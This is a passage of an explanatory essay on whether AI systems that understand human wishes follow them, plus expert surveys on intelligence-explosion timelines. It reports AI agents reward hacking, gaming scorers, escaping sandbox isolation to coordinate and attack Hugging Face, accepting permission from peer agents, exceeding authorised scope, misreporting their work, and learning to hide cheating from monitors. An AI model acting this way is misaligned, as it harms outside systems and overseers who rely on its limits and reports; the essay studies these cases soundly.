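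Such measurements would be more convincing if outsiders could check them. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to place evaluators from several organisations inside the company, with access to systems and data comparable to its employees'. The evaluators could examine how Anthropic rates its tasks and ask for the spending figures, without which its pace is hard to interpret.

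## When AI systems know what people want and do something else

Companies can safely hand research to agents only if the agents do what people want, and a good score on a test of values doesn't show that they will. An agent that goes against people's wishes may have misread them, meaning that it had a false belief about what they wanted or about its own situation and would have acted differently with a true one. Or it may have disregarded them, meaning that it recognised that people wouldn't want something and did it anyway, which better understanding wouldn't prevent.

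In early cases of reward hacking, the AI systems did not know what people wanted. In a well-known example, a program learning to play a boat-racing game kept collecting the same targets for points and never finished the race. It had no concept of a race, so it could not have known that anyone wanted it to finish.

### Cheating that the model itself disowned

Language models have some idea of what people intend. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a task in which OpenAI's o3 had to write a very fast program. The model instead found the answer the scoring software had already calculated and returned it. METR asked o3 ten times whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, it reliably claimed that its shortcuts were what the user wanted.

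A judgement that a model gives after acting may not have influenced what it did. METR therefore also tried stating the intention beforehand, by adding instructions to another task and running each version 20 times. According to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), o3 planned to cheat in 16 of the 20 runs with the original instructions, and in 19 when told to use only methods the designer had probably intended. The increase may be chance, but the instruction clearly didn't solve the problem. When METR presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 still cheated in 14 of the 20 runs.

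The model may have treated the tasks as puzzles in which any trick is allowed. That excuse is reasonable under the original instructions but poor when the instructions rule out tricks. METR also paid people to score well on its tasks and knows of only one who cheated in this way, though it notes that people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

METR attributes the cheating to training that rewards whatever gets a high score, which cheating sometimes does. Developers also train models to follow instructions, but METR's tasks probably resemble the score-based training more. If so, o3 knew what users wanted but had learned that doing something else was rewarded in this sort of setting.

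### Emergent misalignment

Training a model on one bad habit can also change its behaviour in unrelated areas, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't tell the user. The model then sometimes gave alarming answers to questions unrelated to code, such as that AI should enslave people. It gave such answers about 20 per cent of the time on a selected set of questions, and the original model never did.

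In a second version of the experiment, the user asked for insecure code to use in a computer security class. The code was just as insecure, but the broad change did not appear. What the model learned evidently depended on whether it was deceiving the user or helping them, so it must have been able to tell the two apart.

The experiment suggests that the model knew a good deal about human values before the training, because the training examples contained only code and could not have taught it which opinions about slavery people find repugnant. It probably kept this knowledge afterwards, since a model that no longer knew right from wrong should have given confused answers rather than recognisably villainous ones. This is an inference from its answers, and a more direct check would be to ask the retrained model whether people would approve of what it had just written, as METR did with o3.

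Later work supports the view that narrow training redirects tendencies a model already has. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that narrow training damaged a model's answers to some questions far more than others. The model's internal activity on a question before the training helped predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. The researchers also varied the training schedule, hoping to find a model that learned the narrow task equally well with less harm to its general conduct, but found no strong example.

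The bad habit can be reward hacking itself. In 2025, Mia Taylor and colleagues trained models on harmless examples of it, and the models then cheated in new ways and sometimes behaved harmfully in unrelated situations. The same year, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that models that learned to cheat on programming tasks also became more deceptive under some conditions, and sabotaged work. A company that lets a model cheat in training may therefore get a model that behaves worse in other ways, even if its understanding of people stays the same.

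### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Many of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents offline and prevent them from communicating, but they found a way to leave one another messages and reach the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

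The agents soon worked out how to produce the hidden text without breaking into anything, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about the scorer so that they could fool this check. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have had full marks days earlier by submitting what they had.

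The agents understood the limits of the task. In the recorded reasoning that METR examined in August, one agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another accepted that the attack was outside the intended scope and continued because the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. In the transcripts that METR checked for this, it found no agent that concluded the attack was an intended part of the test. The recorded reasoning contradicts a July report in Fortune (2026) that the AI didn't know it was hacking and may not have considered its work cheating.

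Some agents are harder to classify. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes one that stopped because the user had not asked it to attack outside systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first welcomed this as authorisation. It had understood the task, but it either misjudged who could give it permission or accepted the permission because it was convenient. OpenAI had trained its agents to work together in some settings, which may have made them too ready to take orders from one another.

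Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of a high score, because the results would help the others. A few refused to join the attack on ethical grounds, and one vetoed a plan to email the owner of a dataset, saying it would be manipulative. But of the agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90 per cent took part. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, but none that tried to.

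This is the clearest evidence of disregard, but it has limits. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had far more text than they could read, so they relied on AI agents to find the important passages. These reviewing agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack, and METR found that they tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. METR checked whether agents knew they were doing something unintended in only 10 to 30 transcripts. The evidence therefore doesn't show what each of the 700 agents believed, but the bias METR describes would make them look better than they were.

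OpenAI found that agents had increasingly probed forbidden parts of their environment during training that contributed to the main model involved, and that the training had reinforced this probing. It also found that the tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when a model ran with the instructions and software that customers get in ChatGPT. Those instructions may make the limits clearer, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face already recognised the limits. This suggests that a model with the same knowledge can behave very differently depending on how a company runs it.

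### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that ran the test environments, the models had internet access, although their instructions described the environment as a simulation without it.

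| Model | What it concluded about its target | What it did next |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Real, though in two runs it decided that the real company must be part of the exercise | Continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | Simulated, after considering that it might be real | Published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems |
| An internal research model (one run) | Simulated at first, then real | Stopped |

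The internal model misread its situation and corrected itself, but only after it had broken into one company's application. Two of the four Opus runs could also count as misreadings, because the model told itself that the company was part of the exercise. The other two look more like disregard. Anthropic says that models which recognised a real system and continued did so because they assumed it was part of the challenge, but its description of the four runs attributes that reasoning to only two.

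Mythos 5 is the hardest to classify. It noted early on that publishing the software would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026, and never reconsidered. Its belief was false, so this was a misreading. But the belief also allowed it to continue, and it kept that belief through a long struggle to get an email address and an account, from which Anthropic thinks a person would have realized that the setting was real. If training rewards finishing the task, it may also reward whatever beliefs make finishing seem permissible. Such a system would not have to disregard people's wishes openly, because it could reliably find a reason to think they didn't apply.

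Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That is fair for most of what happened, since the company had told the models something false and instructed them to attack. It is less convincing for the moments when the models had evidence that the instructions were wrong.

### The withholding of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in a statement quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* that the model fell short in staying within its authorised scope and in telling users what work it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model could carry on without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when that was unsafe.

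Nobody outside OpenAI can say whether the agents misunderstood what people wanted or disregarded it. An agent that exceeds its scope may have misjudged its limits, and one that gives a false account of its work may have lost track of what it did. OpenAI has not published the reasoning that would distinguish these mistakes from deliberate overreach and lying, and was still planning to investigate the cause.

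There is more evidence about the earlier GPT-6 Astra, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested in simulated hacking scenarios. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model completed an attack on software outside the test's scope in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sometimes it reasoned that an action was out of scope but went ahead because the action seemed harmless or nobody had explicitly forbidden it. In some of those runs, the instructions had said that anything not listed was out of scope, so the action had been forbidden. The claim of harmlessness is harder to judge, because AISI allows that the model may have suspected it was in a simulation, where the attack really would have been harmless.

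Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", on which GPT-6.1 Astra had improved. An agent that gives up at the first obstacle isn't very useful, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face rarely gave up even on tasks that seemed impossible. Developers have to teach a model which obstacles it should try to overcome and which it should treat as limits.

### How often models do what people mean

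Models usually do what people mean. An agent asked to make a failing test pass will normally fix the code rather than delete the test, even if nobody told it not to delete the test. To measure this directly, researchers would count how often a model follows the intention when the literal wording permits something else. The available figures are for violations instead, and they vary enormously with the setting.

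METR detected cheating in 0.7 per cent of o3's runs on its larger set of tasks. On a smaller set, where the model could read the whole scoring program, the rate was roughly 30 per cent. METR thinks it may have missed some cases in both sets. Anthropic's figure of six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500, covers only break-ins to real systems, so it is weak evidence of how often models exceeded their limits in less serious ways.

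OpenAI reports in its safety overview that GPT-6 Astra stays within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol, whereas AISI found Astra several times more likely to carry out an unauthorised attack. Both could be right, because a model might behave better in ordinary work but worse when hacking. OpenAI's evidence includes a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, while AISI tested hacking without the usual safeguards. The newsletter Transformer also points out that Astra is unusually good at recognising tests, which makes its good behaviour in them less reassuring.

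Even a low rate of cheating matters when a company runs many agents. If 30,000 agents each completed one task a day and cheated at o3's lower rate, there would be about 210 cases of cheating a day.

### What this implies for more capable systems

The Hugging Face attack provides many clear cases of AI agents that understood people's wishes and did not follow them. One such case is enough to refute the idea that a system will follow people's wishes because it understands them. Loosemore expected an intelligent system to notice a conflict with people's wishes and resolve it in their favour, but some of the agents noticed the conflict, wrote it down and went against those wishes anyway.

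Unlike Bensinger's genie, which follows its instructions too exactly, the agents violated both the wording and the intent of theirs. The ExploitGym instructions restricted them to the specified weakness. Better instructions would not have been enough, because the agents put passing ahead of following the instructions they had.

Greater ability could make this behaviour rarer or more common. A more capable agent would find fewer tasks impossible, and might have realised that the scorer made no check that would justify attacking anyone. It would also have more ways to cheat, and could choose ones that people cannot detect. METR warned in 2025 that punishing a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating may teach it to cheat where the monitor can't see. Nearly all the evidence that models disregard what people want comes from models that wrote their plans down openly. If later models are caught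 cheating less often, they may have stopped cheating or become better at hiding it.

Developers evidently cannot count on alignment to improve along with ability. GPT-6.1 Astra became better at complex tasks but worse at respecting limits. The newest of Anthropic's three models was the only one to stop, but Anthropic warns that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison.

None of the incidents shows a system with a lasting goal of its own, which many arguments about superintelligence assume. The agents pursued tasks that people had given them or aims they picked up from other agents. People could still stop them. Hugging Face cut off their access, and OpenAI shut down the remaining runs about a week after the attack ended. The same disregard for limits would be more dangerous in a far more capable system, even without any new goal, because the system might also disregard the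 limits that allow people to shut it down.

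## What experts and forecasters believe

Nobody can yet observe a superintelligence, so arguments about one often appeal to what experts expect. AI researchers have answered questions about the first two premises in several surveys. The surveys define the key terms differently, and most invited researchers do not reply.

### Whether AI progress could feed on itself

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI conferences in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. One question presents an argument for an intelligence explosion, which holds that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, their improvements will speed up further progress, and in under five years technology as a whole could be advancing more than ten times as fast. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) reported that the median respondent gave this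 argument about an even chance of being broadly correct. In the 2023 survey, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a majority again gave it an even chance or better.

The question assumes that AI does nearly all the research, so someone who thinks that is a century away can still agree with the argument, while someone who expects AI to improve itself slowly would have to disagree. The answers therefore show how strong researchers expect the feedback to be once research is automated, but not how many of them accept the first premise.

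A small online poll by the news site Cybernews asked directly about recursive self-improvement, defined as a system helping to create a better version of itself that can then continue the process with little human intervention. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports the answers 103 researchers gave in early October 2026. About 26 per cent said such systems already exist, 21 per cent expected them within two years, 35 per cent expected them in three to 25 years, and 3 per cent said they would never exist. Even if the sample were random, the 26 per cent figure could be off by eight or nine percentage points. The researchers who said such systems already exist may also be interpreting "little human intervention" loosely, since staff at AI companies still choose the research goals.

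Interviews are better at showing why researchers disagree. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews with 25 researchers, out of 182 invited, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, often because it would speed up all the others. Only two clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement, but 16 interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth.

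Participants raised computing power as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in five. Fifteen participants distinguished having good research ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected having the ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them thought that AI could easily produce ideas but would struggle to tell which were good. A PhD student said that most research ideas are mediocre and a few matter enormously, that experts with decades of experience find it hard to pick those few out, and that models tend to learn what is typical in their data. A researcher at one of the companies thought the important threshold was whether a model could rank its own answers, because human time would then stop being the constraint. The self-training experiments in which a model's judge approved more and more wrong answers suggest that judging answers is a real difficulty.

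The company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated research through steady improvement, while the academics more often expected major obstacles. Some of the company researchers had seen earlier objections turn out to be false, and they said their managers encouraged discussion of the subject. Academics said that anyone who raised it risked looking like a crank, in a field with a history of broken promises going back decades. The split doesn't show which group is right, because people at the companies know more about the newest systems, but people who already believe in rapid progress are also more likely to take jobs there.

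Field and colleagues recruited seven of their 25 participants through papers on self-improvement and related topics, eight through workshops and ten through personal contacts, including contacts from an AI safety training programme. The figure of 20 out of 25 therefore also does not show what AI researchers in general think, and Field and colleagues make no claim about a consensus.

### When machines would surpass people, and by how much

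AI Impacts also asks when "high-level machine intelligence" will arrive, which it defines as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It separately asks when machines could fully automate every occupation. The table shows the dates by which respondents, taken together, gave each a 50% chance of happening.

| Round | Respondents | Response rate | Machines better at every task | Every occupation automatable |
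|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

AI Impacts published the latest survey round in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and the Hungarian news site Portfolio compares it with earlier rounds in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The first date has moved 19 years closer in eight years, with the largest change between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT came out. Part of the change may come from a different mix of respondents. AI Impacts invited authors from two machine-learning conferences for the 2022 round (*2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2022), but drew on six conferences and journals for the last two rounds.

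A machine that was slightly better than people at everything would count as high-level machine intelligence, so these dates don't show when machines might vastly exceed human ability. AI Impacts also asks how likely it is that, once such machines exist, others will soon be vastly better than people at all professions. The median answer in 2022 was 10 per cent within two years and 60 per cent within thirty, compared with 10 and 50 per cent in 2016. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) describes a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which experts likewise expected superintelligence to follow within 30 years. These answers are close to Chalmers's forecast of decades and give little support to a jump within months.

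The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports later dates from a panel that includes AI scientists, economists and "superforecasters", people with very good records in earlier forecasting. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute asked them about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

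- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median date for it is 2050, and the superforecasters' is 2047. The experts' answers together imply roughly a 40 per cent chance by 2050, half of the 80 per cent.

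The definition is very demanding, since it would exclude a system that outperformed every mathematician and programmer but was a poor sales manager. AI could therefore take over AI research long before the panel agreed that AGI existed, so 2050 is not a forecast of when self-improvement might take off. In one respect, though, the definition is less demanding than Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, because it requires a system to beat very good professionals, not the best ones.

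### The joint paper of September 2026

Some prominent researchers expect a much faster change. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI is on track to automate most, and possibly all, AI research within a few years. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern neural networks, along with OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark.

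They point to tentative extrapolations in which AI would complete months-long research projects by mid-2028. Using Ho and Whitfill's estimates of the return to research, they also calculate that progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation, if the return stayed at those levels and no other bottleneck appeared.

The paper describes the evidence as preliminary and sometimes mixed, and gives no probability that an intelligence explosion will happen. It acknowledges that AI has not yet made research productive enough to set one off, and that AI might become superhuman at mathematics or hacking long before it is superhuman at everything.

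The paper's 22 signatures add little independent evidence, because its argument relies on the same few estimates that other researchers use, and people sign papers they already agree with. Four signatories list Anthropic, OpenAI or Microsoft as an affiliation, and those companies benefit if people believe their technology is powerful. But the paper also asks governments to consider requiring AI companies to report on their automated research and meet conditions before continuing it, which is harder to explain as advertising.

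### Predictions by company leaders

Company leaders have made bolder predictions, two of which appear in Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. Early in 2025, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei predicted systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. The Forecasting Research Institute defines AGI in similar terms, but the date its experts gave is more than twenty years later. Late in 2024, Elon Musk, who owns an AI company, predicted that AI would be more intelligent than any single person by the end of 2025. On any ordinary reading he was wrong, since in November 2025 one of OpenAI's leading models still failed half the time on software tasks that take a person less than three hours.

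A startup founder whom Field and colleagues interviewed pointed out that the companies need to raise billions of dollars every year, which depends on managing investors' expectations. The Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* gives a similar warning about hype, but adds that Hinton and Bengio, who do not run AI companies, both think superintelligence could arrive in as little as five years. The institute campaigns on the dangers of AI, so it has its own reasons to stress that superintelligence may be near. Company leaders see unreleased models that outsiders do not. Their financial interest is a good reason not to take their dates on trust, but it doesn't refute their arguments.

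### Whether AI understands people

Pollsters have asked far less about the third premise. None of the interview questions that Field and colleagues list is about whether AI understands language or human values. AI Impacts has asked researchers how important the problem of AI with the wrong goals is, but that question is about motivation rather than understanding.

The most relevant survey is *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* by Julian Michael and colleagues, who questioned researchers in natural language processing in May and June 2022. Respondents split almost exactly in half on whether a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language "in some non-trivial sense".

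That result measures how divided the field was over Bender and Koller's argument, but is a poor guide to current opinion because the survey came before ChatGPT and few systems in use today learn only from text. People on opposite sides may also have agreed about what a text-only model could do and disagreed only about whether to call it understanding. The question does not cover human values, so tests of what models can do are much better evidence than expert opinion on that part of the premise.

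### How wording and method change the answers

In the 2024 round of the AI Impacts survey, respondents expected machines to be better at every task 56 years before every occupation could be automated. This gap is very hard to make sense of, since an occupation consists of tasks. Portfolio reports that the survey's organisers do not know why it is so large, though the definitions and how the questions were asked may explain some of it. AI Impacts' *FAQ* accepts that answers depend on seemingly minor wording choices, and says the project therefore keeps every version of a question from one round to the next.

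Analysts also have to make choices after the answers come in. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that each respondent gives only three pairs of a year and a probability. Suppose a researcher gives a 10 per cent chance by 2035, 30 per cent by 2045 and 45 per cent by 2065. To estimate the year by which she would give a 50 per cent chance, an analyst has to fit a curve to her answers. The analyst must then combine her curve with those of hundreds of other respondents, and there is more than one reasonable way to do each step.

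The choice of average can make a large difference. When AI Impacts asked in 2024 how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, the mean answer was 18 per cent and the median was 10 per cent, up from a median of 5 per cent in 2023. News reports that call any of these figures the chance of extinction omit the loss of human power, which the question also covered.

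### Who replies

AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations for the 2024 round of its survey and received 2,052 replies, including some from people it had invited by mistake. Critics suspect that researchers who worry about AI are more likely to answer a survey about its dangers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that such surveys may instead attract researchers who are optimistic about what AI can achieve. In 2023 AI Impacts looked up details of many people who had not replied, and found that most groups had responded at similar rates. This is reassuring about the groups it could compare, but researchers with the same job and background may still hold opposite views, and those views may affect whether they reply.

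The AI Impacts survey probably under-represents employees of the leading companies, because it takes its names from conferences where those companies now publish less. If other company researchers are as confident as the ones Field and colleagues met, including more of them would make the forecast dates earlier. The respondents also answered in December 2024, before Anthropic released Claude Code and more than 18 months before AI Impacts published their answers.

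### The forecasters' record

Recent forecasts of measured progress have tended to be too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how long a task any AI would be able to complete with 80 per cent success by the end of 2026, on METR's measure. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours, which was already close to the forecast with more than seven months of the year left.

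According to the same review of forecasting, a quarter of experts in a 2025 survey put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 at 81 per cent, while another quarter put it at 30 per cent. The more cautious experts did not expect anything like the joint proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 so soon, whether or not that proof counts as AI solving one of the problems. The researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey gave at least an even chance that by 2028 AI could download a language model and fine-tune it without help, but by 2026 the system in Conitzer's trial had trained one from scratch.

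In 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that publishes detailed scenarios of AI development, also shortened its estimate of how long METR's time horizon takes to double. Its previous median was 5.5 months. After seeing results from newer models, one of its two lead forecasters lowered this to 4 months and the other to 4.5.

Good and Musk overestimated progress. They predicted that AI would become generally superior to people, whereas the forecasts that proved too cautious mostly concerned tasks whose results can be checked. A forecaster who underestimated test scores may therefore still be right to expect slow progress in work that is harder to score.
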